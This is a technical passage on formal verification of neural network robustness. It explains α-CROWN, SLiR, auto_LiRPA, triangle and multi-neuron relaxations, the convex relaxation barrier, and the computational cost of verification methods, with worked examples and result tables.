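Exact ties hardly ever occur with trained weights, and intersecting with interval bounds would make the proof succeed here. But the last two columns come from relaxations with equal areas, and only one proves the claim, so area is evidently a poor guide to the final bound. CROWN's column is also looser than DeepZ's in several places, so choosing the smallest area does not guarantee tighter bounds than the parallel strip.

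### Tuning the slopes with gradients

As with DeepZ's strips, the best slope depends on the later weights, so a rule that uses only l and u can't always pick it. Take an input x in [-2, 3] and let y = ReLU(x). The least-area rule picks slope 1. If a later neuron computes y alone, slope 1 gives a lower bound of -2, while slope 0 gives the exact bound, 0. If the later neuron computes y - x, slope 1 gives the exact lower bound, 0, while slope 0 gives -3.

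α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treats each lower slope as an adjustable parameter α between 0 and 1. Back-substitution turns the slopes into a final lower bound through operations that a machine learning library can differentiate. The library computes how the bound changes with each slope, α-CROWN moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and it resets any slope that leaves [0, 1] to the nearest end. Every slope in that range is sound, so α-CROWN can stop after any number of steps and still have a valid bound.

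In the small network, let x5 and x6 have the lower slope α and let x9 have the lower slope β. Back-substitution gives x7 ≥ 2α·x1, which is at least -2α, and hence

x11 - x12 = x9 + 1 ≥ 1 - 2αβ.

This bound is -1 at CROWN's starting point, where α = β = 1. Reducing either slope raises the bound, so gradient ascent reduces both. The proof succeeds once αβ falls below 0.5.

The slopes can also tighten the bounds of later ReLUs. When α reaches 0, x7 can no longer be negative, so the ReLU after it becomes stable and its upper line is exact too. This is why α-CROWN can beat linear programming, previously the usual way to get tight bounds. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for fixed intervals l and u, the best slopes give the same result as linear programming with both lower bounds of every ReLU. A linear program needs those intervals in advance, because the problem is no longer linear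 if they can vary, but α-CROWN recomputes them at every step.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, the linear program gives a much better bound than back-substitution with untuned slopes, but tuning the slopes by gradient ascent soon gives a better bound than the linear program. When they solved a new linear program using the improved intervals, its bound was only slightly better than α-CROWN's. Gradient ascent can get stuck before reaching the best slopes, but on a graphics processor it can be ten to a hundred times as fast as solving the linear program.

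Tuned slopes do not make a verifier complete, even with branch and bound. When the search splits an unstable ReLU into a negative and a positive case, back-substitution treats the ReLU as exactly 0 in the first and exactly x in the second. It does not check whether any input satisfies all the splits made so far, so it can keep reporting a violation in a case that contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues proved that this can prevent the search from reaching a decision. Their verifier uses linear programming to detect empty cases, but only when back-substitution stops making progress.

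### Errors that slopes cannot remove

α-CROWN tunes only the lower lines, because the upper line of a ReLU leaves nothing to tune. Any other valid upper line lies above it over the whole interval. Some of the remaining error comes from these upper lines, as in the bound x7 ≤ 3, where the true maximum is 2.

Zelazny and colleagues explain that such bounds are detached, meaning they never touch the true function. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is 1 - |x3|/2 for x5 and 1 - |x4|/2 for x6. Since |x3| + |x4| is never more than 2, the two gaps always add up to at least 1. The bound x7 ≤ x1 + 2 is therefore too high by at least 1 everywhere, and subtracting 1 leaves it valid. This gives x7 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact. Zelazny and colleagues' verifier, DeepMIP, applies this correction during back-substitution, using a mixed-integer solver at each step to find the smallest gap.

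A different remedy is to assume that the property is false and look for a contradiction. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, give an example with inputs in [-1, 1] and the outputs

y1 = ReLU(x1 - x2) and y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5).

The claim is that y2 exceeds y1. The true difference y2 - y1 is at least 0.5, but DeepPoly's lower bound on it is -0.5, which doesn't prove the claim. Adjusting the lower slope of y1 would not help, because y1 has a negative coefficient in the difference, so the bound uses y1's upper line.

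Yang and colleagues add the assumption y2 ≤ y1 to DeepPoly's constraints and use linear programming to find which inputs remain. Any counterexample must have x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ -2/3, which narrows the range of x1 - x2 from [-2, 2] to [-1/3, 1]. DeepPoly's upper line is much closer over this shorter interval, and the lower bound on y2 - y1 becomes 0.25, which contradicts the assumption and proves that y2 > y1.

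### Other activation functions

The method works for any activation function that a verifier can enclose between two lines. The sigmoid and tanh curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. The line through the two endpoints is therefore a valid lower bound over an entirely positive interval and an upper bound over an entirely negative one. For the remaining bounds, DeepPoly draws a line through one endpoint with the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u. CROWN uses tangents instead, and finds a suitable point of contact by binary search if the interval contains 0.

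DeepPoly and CROWN therefore give different bounds on these networks. For tanh over [-2, 2], DeepPoly's upper line touches the curve at the right end but is at 0.68 at the left end, where tanh is -0.96. CROWN's upper line touches the curve at the left end and rises to about 1.36 at the right end, where tanh is 0.96. The area between the upper line and the curve is considerably smaller for CROWN.

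Max-pooling outputs the largest of several neurons. If one neuron's lower bound is above all the others' upper bounds, DeepPoly sets the output equal to that neuron. Otherwise, it uses the neuron with the highest lower bound as the linear lower bound. The upper bound is the highest of the neurons' upper bounds, a constant that does not depend on the inputs.

Many newer networks use activation functions such as GELU, found in GPT and BERT, for which good lines are harder to derive. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, by Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), introduces a method called SLiR that replaces these separate derivations with one construction. For an activation function f and any slope m, the line mx + b is a valid upper bound if

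b = max of f(x) - mx over [l, u].

The minimum gives a lower bound in the same way. Any slope then gives a sound bound, so gradient methods can tune the upper slope as well as the lower one.

This maximum changes with the slope, so it has to be computed quickly. For functions such as the sigmoid, it occurs at l, at u or at a point where f has slope m, and a formula gives those points. For other functions, SLiR encloses f between two piecewise linear functions before tuning begins, then checks only the ends of their segments. SLiR also limits the slopes to a range, because another line would always be better than one with a slope outside it. For an unstable ReLU's lower line that range is 0 to 1, but for one activation function and interval it was only 0.057 to 0.125.

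Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN on MNIST networks, using 100 images per network and ε = 8/255. With GELU, for which α-CROWN has specially derived lines, SLiR proved 75 images robust and α-CROWN proved 70. With x·tanh(x), SLiR proved 86 and α-CROWN proved 9. α-CROWN breaks functions it does not support directly into simpler operations and relaxes each one, so the errors accumulate. SLiR usually took longer on the MNIST networks, about 1.7 times as long for GELU. On a CIFAR-10 network with x·tanh(x), neither method proved any image robust.

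### From layers to arbitrary computation graphs

Back-substitution as described so far assumes that each layer feeds only the next. Modern networks also skip layers, split into branches or multiply two computed values, and researchers used to derive and program new bounds for each design. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) automated this in a library called auto_LiRPA. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, the paper's general term for methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly.

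auto_LiRPA represents a network as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation and the arrows show which results it uses. Each type of operation comes with a rule that takes the coefficients on its output and returns coefficients on its inputs, plus a constant. The library starts at the final output and applies these rules backwards until only the inputs have coefficients. Automatic differentiation computes gradients in a similar way, with one local rule per operation. Xu and colleagues proved that the result is sound for any graph without cycles if the individual rules are sound.

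The order of the steps matters where branches meet. In the earlier sum x7 + x8, which equals 2·x5, x7 and x8 both use x6, with coefficients 1 and -1. auto_LiRPA adds these coefficients before it replaces x6, so they cancel and it obtains the exact upper bound of 4. If it replaced x6 separately in each branch, it would use the upper line in one and the lower line in the other, and the bound would rise to 5.

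The rules for nonlinear operations still need numerical intervals for their inputs. Computing every interval by back-substitution gives tight bounds but is slow in a large graph. auto_LiRPA can instead take these intervals from IBP and use back-substitution only for the final output. In the small network, IBP gives x7 the looser range [0, 4], which is still enough to show that the next ReLU is stable, and back-substitution then puts the margin in [1, 4] as before. Another option is a forward mode, which expresses each node's bounds in terms of the inputs as it moves through the graph.

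The variation can come from any node without inputs of its own, including the weights. The input region can be any shape, not only a box or a ball, as long as the library can find the extreme values of a linear formula over it. For text, Xu and colleagues allowed a limited number of words to change to synonyms and found the extremes by dynamic programming. They tested this on sentiment classifiers that had not been trained for robustness, with at most one word changed. For a Transformer, a network design common in language models, the forward mode combined with back-substitution gave a certified accuracy of 65.0%, while IBP gave 0.6%. For an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, the same combination certified nothing because its bounds were too loose.

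Graphs can also include components that are not neural networks. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verify systems in which a network steers a physical process, such as an aircraft, over many time steps. They enclose each nonlinear equation of motion between two linear functions of several variables. As in SLiR, any choice of slopes gives sound bounds because the method adjusts the offsets to fit. These enclosures become nodes in the same graph as the network, so back-substitution can carry dependencies from one time step to the next.

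## Polyhedral relaxations and the limit of treating each neuron alone

Intervals, zonotopes and DeepPoly's bounds all describe convex polyhedra, sets defined by a finite list of linear inequalities. A verifier that allowed any polyhedron could keep every linear relation between neurons, but the list of inequalities would soon become too long to handle. Even such a verifier could not bring the upper bound on x7 below 3 if it relaxed each ReLU separately. Reaching the true maximum of 2 requires a constraint that involves more than a single ReLU's input and output.

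### Why general polyhedra grow too large

To bound a neuron in terms of the inputs, a verifier has to eliminate the neurons in between. The standard method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes a variable by combining each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. Removing a neuron with 10 lower and 10 upper bounds therefore replaces 20 inequalities with 100, and removing the next neuron can multiply the number again.

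*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) points out that back-substitution can be seen as this same elimination. The computation stays small because each neuron has only one lower and one upper bound. A linear programming solver can handle more than one of each because it keeps every neuron as a variable instead of eliminating it.

### The triangle relaxation as one linear program

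For an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u] and output y, the smallest convex set that contains the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities define it:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x - l)/(u - l).

A verifier that uses this triangle relaxation for every unstable ReLU minimises the margin between two classes subject to these constraints:

- every input lies in its interval;
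- every affine neuron equals its weighted sum plus its bias;
- every stable ReLU equals its input or 0;
- every unstable ReLU satisfies the three inequalities above.

If the minimum is positive for every wrong class, the network is robust. The number of variables and constraints grows linearly with the number of neurons. However, each triangle depends on the bounds l and u, and to get the tightest values, the verifier must first solve two smaller linear programs for every hidden neuron, working from the first layer to the last.

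DeepPoly and DeepZ solve looser versions of this program without a solver. DeepPoly drops one of the two lower bounds, while DeepZ replaces both with a weighted average of them, λx. Either way, each ReLU has one line below it and one above, and back-substitution finds the exact optimum of the simplified program.

The simplification loses precision in the small network, where x7 and x7 - x1 both have a true minimum of 0. DeepPoly, with slope 0 for both ReLUs, gets a lower bound of 0 for x7 but only -1 for x7 - x1. DeepZ, with slope 0.5, gets -1 for x7 and 0 for x7 - x1. The linear program gets 0 for both quantities because it includes both lower bounds on each ReLU and can combine them differently for each quantity.

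### Why the program stops at 3, and what removes the error

The linear program does not improve the upper bound on x7, because the triangle has only one upper line and DeepPoly already uses it. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both x3 and x4 equal 1, and the triangles allow x5 and x6 to be 1.5 each. This point satisfies every constraint in the program and gives x7 = 3.

Each triangle is as tight as possible for an input in [-2, 2]. But the pairs (x3, x4) fill only the diamond from the first section, described by

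|x3 + x4| ≤ 2 and |x3 - x4| ≤ 2,

since the sum is 2·x1 and the difference is 2·x2. The linear program does contain these relations, but it draws each triangle without using them.

Relaxing the two ReLUs together over the diamond gives an exact upper bound of 2 on ReLU(x3) + ReLU(x4). This function is convex, so its maximum over the diamond is at a corner. It equals 2 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 0 at (-2, 0) and (0, -2).

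The joint relaxation also gives a bound that depends on the input. The linear function 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 1 has the same values at the four corners, and a convex function cannot rise above a linear function that matches it at every corner. Hence

x5 + x6 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 1 = x1 + 1.

The two separate upper lines add up to x1 + 2. DeepMIP also reached x1 + 1, but it needed a mixed-integer solver to find the correction.

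### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that verifiers such as DeepZ, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's dual method share a limit on how tight their bounds can be. Its framework covers every method that replaces each activation function with a convex set and bounds the output over the result. For ReLU networks, no such method can give tighter bounds than the linear program with triangle relaxations. Neither can α-CROWN, if linear programs also supply the tightest intervals for the hidden neurons.

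Dual methods can keep the exact ReLU equation instead of relaxing it. They add a penalty for violating the equation and search for the penalty weights, called Lagrange multipliers, that give the best bound. Salman and colleagues proved that this bound is exactly the same as the one from the best convex relaxation of each activation, even though the dual method starts from the original problem. The proof covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over windows that do not overlap.

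To find out how much this limit matters in practice, they solved the full program, which they call LP-ALL, for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The linear programs within a layer are independent, so the researchers spread them over 1,000 CPU nodes. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

One experiment measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as given or after some permitted change. Attacks give a lower bound, and verifiers give an upper bound. An exact mixed-integer solver also ran for up to an hour per problem, and its result is a range where it ran out of time. The table gives the results for three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. "Greedy" is Wong and Kolter's formula-based method.

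| Training | ε | Found by attack | Exact solver | LP-ALL | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On the greedy method's bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, the true robust error is at most 34.4%, so LP-ALL overestimates it by at least 27 percentage points. LP-ALL improves on the greedy method by only 10 points. The relaxation is much closer to the true error for the network in the last row, whose training had pushed its weights towards values that make it easy to verify.

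Another experiment searched for the largest ε at which each method could prove robustness, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest ε that the relaxations could certify. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all the networks. The attacks may have missed closer adversarial examples, which would account for some of the gap, so the comparison with the exact solver is stronger evidence that the relaxation itself is loose.

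Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. The name is slightly misleading, because the barrier applies only to relaxing each activation separately. The joint bound on x5 and x6 is also convex, and it gets past the barrier.

### Groups of neurons: kPoly and PRIMA

In 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues turned joint bounds into a general method in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. Their k-ReLU framework relaxes up to k unstable ReLUs from the same layer together, and the kPoly verifier is built on it. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes the central step as turning additional bounds on the ReLUs' inputs into bounds on their outputs.

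In the small network, back-substitution supplies the additional input bounds, on x3 + x4 and x3 - x4. The signs of x3 and x4 divide the diamond into four pieces. Both ReLUs are linear within each piece, so the outputs are known exactly. The smallest convex set containing all four pieces satisfies x5 + x6 ≤ x1 + 1.

A group of k ReLUs can have 2^k such pieces, so k has to stay small. Finding the exact convex set also takes a lot of computation as groups grow, and PRIMA (2022), a successor to kPoly, approximates it.

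Grouping helps only if the group contains the right neurons. The function max(x1, x2) can be written as x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2), which has one unstable ReLU. With both inputs in [0, 1], the triangle's upper line is 0.5·(x1 - x2) + 0.5, so the bound on the maximum is

x2 + 0.5·(x1 - x2) + 0.5 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 ≤ 1.5.

The true maximum is 1. k-ReLU also gives 1.5 for every k, because there is no other unstable ReLU to put in the group.

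### One ReLU together with its inputs

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues got past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. The triangle relates a ReLU's output only to the weighted sum that enters it, whereas their relaxation relates the output to all the individual terms of that sum, each within its own interval.

The small network shows why this helps. Since x1 is at most 1, x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2. Since x2 is at least -1, 0 is also at most 1 + x2. Therefore x5 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, and the same reasoning gives x5 ≤ 1 + x1. The triangle's upper line, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, is just the average of these two bounds. For x6, the corresponding bounds are 1 + x1 and 1 - x2. Choosing the ones that contain x2 gives

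x7 = x5 + x6 ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 - x2) = 2.

This is exact, even though no inequality involves both ReLUs. The same method works for max(x1, x2) with both inputs in [0, 1]. There, ReLU(x1 - x2) is at most 1 - x2, so the maximum is at most 1.

For the general case, let y = ReLU(w·x + b). Let s_i be the end of input i's interval that makes w_i·x_i smallest, and let t_i be the other end. Choose a set I of inputs, put those inputs at s_i and all others at t_i, and call the resulting value of w·x + b ℓ(I). If ℓ(I) is at least 0 but moving one more input h to s_h would make it negative, then

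y ≤ Σ w_i(x_i - s_i) + ℓ(I)·(x_h - s_h)/(t_h - s_h),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that these upper bounds, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ w·x + b and the input intervals, describe the tightest convex relaxation of an unstable neuron over a box of inputs. A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10^30 of them. That sounds hopeless, but given any point, an algorithm can find the upper bound that it violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs.

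They built two verifiers on this search. OptC2V solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and solves it again. FastC2V computes a bound by back-substitution, reconstructs the neuron values that attain it in the relaxation, and replaces any upper line for which it finds a violated inequality. In the small network, those values could be x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x5 = x6 = 1.5. They violate x5 ≤ 1 + x2 and x6 ≤ 1 - x2, so FastC2V uses these two inequalities as the new upper lines, and the computed bound falls from 3 to 2.

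The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 MNIST test images each method proved robust, excluding those the network misclassified. The last column counts the images on which an attack failed, which is the most any verifier could prove robust. The kPoly figures are from Singh and colleagues.

| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle program | FastC2V | kPoly | OptC2V | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
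| 6 layers of 100, ε = 0.026 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 441 | 429 | 842 |
| 9 layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 506 | 528 | 911 |
| Small convolutional, ε = 0.12 | 162 | 242 | 274 | 347 | 436 | 746 |
| Large convolutional, ε = 0.3 | 652 | 743 | 691 | 736 | 771 | 831 |

On the first three networks, FastC2V verified more images than the triangle program and was much faster, taking 57 seconds per image on the nine-layer network compared with 2,825. One well-chosen upper bound helped more on these networks than having both lower bounds. The exception was the large convolutional network, which had been trained to be easy to verify. Even the best method left hundreds of images undecided on the first three networks, so a large gap remained after getting past the barrier.

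### Cutting planes in back-substitution

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every actual input but excludes some points that the relaxation allows. OptC2V adds such inequalities to a linear program. GCP-CROWN, a 2022 extension of CROWN, uses them in back-substitution, and its cuts can involve neurons from different layers.

The difficulty is that back-substitution replaces one neuron at a time and has no obvious place for an inequality about several. GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier that cannot be negative. Take the cut x5 + x6 ≤ 2 and a multiplier β. Since 2 - x5 - x6 is never negative, adding β times it can only raise the expression being bounded:

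x7 ≤ x5 + x6 + β(2 - x5 - x6) = (1 - β)(x5 + x6) + 2β.

Ordinary back-substitution bounds x5 + x6 by 3, so for β between 0 and 1, x7 is at most 3(1 - β) + 2β = 3 - β. The bound falls from 3 without the cut to 2 at β = 1. Every permitted β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune the multipliers by gradient methods, as α-CROWN tunes slopes.

The verifier still has to find useful cuts. GCP-CROWN takes them from a mixed-integer solver, which can be slow on large networks.

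### Choosing only a few neurons

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute joint bounds for only two or three neurons at a time and use ordinary bounds for the rest. Their method, PMNR, is part of the Marabou verifier.

PMNR's selection rule comes from branch and bound, where verifiers also need to identify the neurons whose relaxation loosens the output bounds most. For each unstable neuron, the rule bounds the network's output separately for each linear piece of the activation function, then averages these bounds. The neuron's score is the width of the resulting output range. PMNR picks the layer with the highest total score and then the highest-scoring neurons in it.

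For d chosen neurons, PMNR forms combinations with coefficients -1, 0 and 1, at least two of them nonzero. There are 3^d - 2d - 1 of these, so two neurons need 4 combinations, three need 20 and four would need 72. To bound a combination, PMNR computes a bound for every way of assigning the neurons to their linear pieces and keeps the weakest, which is valid in all cases. Linear programs then use the new inequalities to tighten the intervals throughout the network.

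Shmuel and Katz illustrate this on a network with two inputs whose output should never be negative. DeepPoly's lower bound is -0.15, so the proof fails. Under a simplified score that adds up the widths of the neurons' intervals, the first layer totals 12 and the second 20. PMNR chooses the two neurons in the second layer, computes eight joint bounds, and raises the lower bound to 0.1. Using both layers requires twelve joint bounds and gives the same lower bound.

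In tests on 344 robustness problems for MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per problem, Marabou solved 301 with PMNR, 202 with DeepPoly alone, and 94 with PMNR-ALL, which computes joint bounds for nearly all unstable neurons. The difference was greatest on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where Marabou solved 98 of 100 problems with PMNR, 33 with DeepPoly and none with PMNR-ALL. But on one small network with a softmax, it solved all 36 problems with PMNR-ALL and 29 with PMNR.

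These results support being selective, but they do not show that PMNR beats kPoly or PRIMA, because PMNR-ALL is Shmuel and Katz's own stand-in for such methods. PMNR also runs linear programs that the DeepPoly version does not, so part of its advantage may come from those rather than from the joint bounds.

### What single-neuron relaxations cannot analyse exactly

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different bounds, so replacing a network with another that computes the same function might avoid a loose bound. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which functions can be computed by some ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every input box. They considered continuous piecewise linear functions, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute.

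For functions of a single input, tighter relaxations do help:

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly or triangle | yes | yes | left open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

The absolute value function shows the difference between the first two rows. When it is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) on [-1, 1], interval bounds give [0, 2], and Mirman and colleagues had earlier proved that no other ReLU network makes interval bounds exact for it. The triangle relaxation bounds the two ReLUs from above by 0.5·x + 0.5 and -0.5·x + 0.5, which add up to the true maximum of 1.

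The triangle also leaves more freedom in building the network. A convex function with n linear pieces needs n - 1 ReLUs, one for each change of slope, and each ReLU can be active to the left or right of that change. The triangle gives exact bounds for all 2^(n-1) resulting networks. If DeepPoly always uses slope 0, its bounds are exact for only one network of the corresponding form.

With two inputs, this advantage disappears. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for max(x1, x2) has exact triangle bounds on every box. The proof uses a small neighbourhood of a point where x1 = x2, chosen so that every ReLU either never switches there or switches exactly where x1 = x2. Such a point exists because a finite network has finitely many linear regions. On that neighbourhood, a linear function plus a single multiple of ReLU(x1 - x2) can replace the whole network without loosening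 the triangle bounds. To compute the maximum, this smaller network must be x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2). When both inputs range over [0, 1], its triangle upper bound is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

The maximum is convex and never decreases when an input rises, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range there. The triangle relaxation still fails to give that range. Every other relaxation that bounds a ReLU using only its own input is at least as loose, so it fails too.

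### What joint relaxations add, and where they fail

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether joint relaxations remove the barrier altogether. The strongest possible layer-by-layer relaxation takes the tightest convex set for all neurons of a layer at once, which requires too much computation for any practical verifier on a large network. They showed, with computer-checked proofs, that even this relaxation's error can be arbitrarily large.

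A network with one input in [-1, 1] is enough to show why. Its first layer computes u1 = ReLU(x + 1) and u2 = ReLU(x). As x rises, the pair (u1, u2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). Any convex set containing this bent path also contains the point (1, 0.5), halfway between its ends. Let the remaining layers compute

2T·|u1 - 1| + 2T·|u2 - 0.5|

for some positive number T. On the path, this is never below T, but at (1, 0.5) it is 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time has no means of excluding that point later, so its lower bound is too low by at least T, and T can be as large as one likes.

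Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not solve the problem either. Mao and colleagues proved the same result for relaxations that cover any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%. Their proof inserts layers that copy their inputs unchanged between the two parts of the network, until no group of layers relaxed together reaches from one part to the other. The results extend to sigmoid and tanh networks. Only a relaxation of the whole network at once is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original verification problem.

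They also prove a positive result. For any ReLU network and any one convex input region, there is an equivalent network on which the strongest layerwise relaxation is exact. The construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so it requires knowing the answer in advance. They contrast this with the impossibility result for single-neuron relaxations, but the two results have different conditions. Baader and colleagues require one network to have exact bounds on every box, while the clipping construction is for one chosen region. For one region, even interval bounds can be exact. If the output y has the true range [m, n], appending

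n - ReLU(n - m - ReLU(y - m))

leaves y unchanged and keeps the interval within [m, n].

The maximum function gives better evidence for joint relaxations. Mao and colleagues use a relaxation that includes one ReLU's output and the inputs to the whole layer. For the maximum of two inputs, written as x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2), it bounds the ReLU by 1 - x2, as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' method does, and the result is exact. Mao and colleagues extend the argument to d inputs by taking the maximum of the first two, then the maximum of that result and the third, and so on. Each step is exact because the running maximum and the next input vary independently.

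Branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation needs 2^(d-1) branches to compute the exact range of this network. Splitting one ReLU decides which of two inputs is larger and leaves two subproblems, each the maximum of d - 1 inputs, so the number of branches doubles at every step. For 20 inputs, this gives 524,288 branches. The joint relaxation needs no splits, and its number of constraints grows in proportion to d.

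That count applies when the search continues until every ReLU is stable, which guarantees an exact range. A verifier that only has to prove a given property can often stop much earlier. For example, the triangle's bound of 1.5 is enough to prove that the maximum of two inputs in [0, 1] is below 1.6, so the verifier doesn't need to split at all.

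## What relational bounds cost in time and memory

Relational verifiers do more work than IBP because they calculate with rows of coefficients instead of single numbers. On a network with five layers of 1,000 neurons, DeepPoly needs about 2,000 times as many multiplications as IBP. Run times usually differ by much less, often by a factor of about 10 to 20 on small networks, because graphics processors (GPUs) are far more efficient at DeepPoly's large matrix products than at IBP's small ones. On the largest networks tested so far, run times differ by a factor of several hundred or more.

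### Counting multiplications

Take a network with L affine layers, each with n inputs and n outputs, and a ReLU after every neuron except those in the last layer. Running it on one input takes n² multiplications per layer. IBP multiplies W by the centre and |W| by the radius, so it takes 2n² per layer and 2n²L in total. For n = 1,000 and L = 5, that makes 10^7 multiplications. These counts ignore the ReLUs, which add very little.

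DeepPoly's back-substitution starts with one row of n coefficients for the neuron it is bounding. Each step back to an earlier affine layer multiplies this row by an n × n weight matrix, which takes n² multiplications. A neuron in layer k needs k - 1 such steps. The lower and upper bounds need separate rows, since they use different lines at unstable ReLUs, so the neuron takes 2(k - 1)n² multiplications. The average over all layers is (L - 1)n², which agrees with the growth of n²L per neuron that Singh and colleagues gave when they introduced DeepPoly. With n neurons in each layer, the total is

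2n³(0 + 1 + ... + (L - 1)) = n³L(L - 1),

or about n³L² for a deep network. In the example this is 2 × 10^10, which is 2,000 times the count for intervals. The ratio of the two counts is n(L - 1)/2, so it grows with both width and depth.

DeepZ multiplies each weight matrix by a coefficient matrix with one column per noise symbol, which generally takes n² multiplications per column. The inputs supply n columns, and each unstable ReLU adds another. A new column has only one nonzero entry, because its symbol affects only one neuron at first, so the next affine layer can process it with far fewer than n² multiplications. The same is true of the input columns in the first layer. Excluding these initial multiplications, DeepZ performs n³(L - 1) multiplications if every ReLU is stable and n³L(L - 1)/2 if every ReLU is unstable. In the example, that is between 4 × 10^9 and 10^10.

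DeepZ's maximum is half of DeepPoly's count because the two lines of its strip are parallel. Its lower and upper bounds therefore have the same coefficients and can share one matrix. Fast-Lin's bounds can also share a matrix, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that CROWN took about twice as long.

Zonotopes take less computation when few inputs can vary. If an attacker may change only three pixels, the coefficient matrix starts with three columns instead of one for every pixel. DeepPoly saves almost no computation here, because its rows still need coefficients for all the hidden neurons they pass through.

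The linear program with triangle relaxations contains every weight once, so it has about n²L nonzero coefficients, or 5 million in the example. Getting the tightest intervals can require solving two programs for each of the 4,000 hidden neurons. If each solver iteration passes over the weights once, a single iteration of all 8,000 programs takes about as many multiplications as DeepPoly's whole analysis, and solvers typically need many iterations. This is why Salman and colleagues' experiments took 22 CPU-years.

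For multi-neuron methods, the additional work depends on the number of groups. Relaxing two ReLUs together requires lower and upper bounds on the sum and difference of their inputs, which takes four back-substitutions in addition to the four DeepPoly already performs for the two neurons separately. Pairing each neuron with one other therefore doubles the back-substitution work, and pairing every neuron with every other in a layer of n neurons multiplies it by n. The verifier must also compute the joint relaxations and, usually, solve a linear program that includes them.

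### Memory

IBP stores two numbers per neuron and can discard each layer's bounds once it has computed the next layer's. In the example, it stores about 2,000 numbers at a time, which is negligible compared with the network's 5 million weights.

DeepPoly's stored bounds take little space as well. The bounds on an affine neuron are its weights, and those on a ReLU need only two slopes and a constant. Back-substitution uses most of the memory. For a whole layer, it needs one n × n matrix for the lower bounds and another for the upper bounds. In the example, the two matrices hold 2 million numbers, or 8 megabytes at four bytes each. But image networks can have layers of 100,000 neurons, for which the matrices would take 80 gigabytes, as much as a large data-centre GPU holds. A verifier can avoid this by back-substituting a few neurons at a time, since their rows do not depend on one another.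 This reduces the memory without adding multiplications, although very small groups use a GPU less efficiently.

A zonotope's coefficient matrix can grow at every ReLU layer. If all the ReLUs in the example are unstable, the matrix ends with 5,000 columns and 5 million entries. Order reduction limits this growth but loses some of the relations.

| Method | Multiplications | For n = 1,000, L = 5 | Numbers held at once |
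|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2n²L | 10^7 | 2,000 |
| DeepZ | n³(L - 1) to n³L(L - 1)/2 | 4 × 10^9 to 10^10 | up to 5 million |
| DeepPoly | n³L(L - 1) | 2 × 10^10 | 2 million, or fewer in groups |
| Triangle programs | about n³L(L - 1) per solver iteration | about 2 × 10^10 per iteration | 5 million, plus the solver's workspace |

### Using the structure of convolutions

The counts above assume that every neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends only on a small window of the previous layer, and all positions share the same weights. A verifier can skip the coefficients that must be zero and store repeated ones once.

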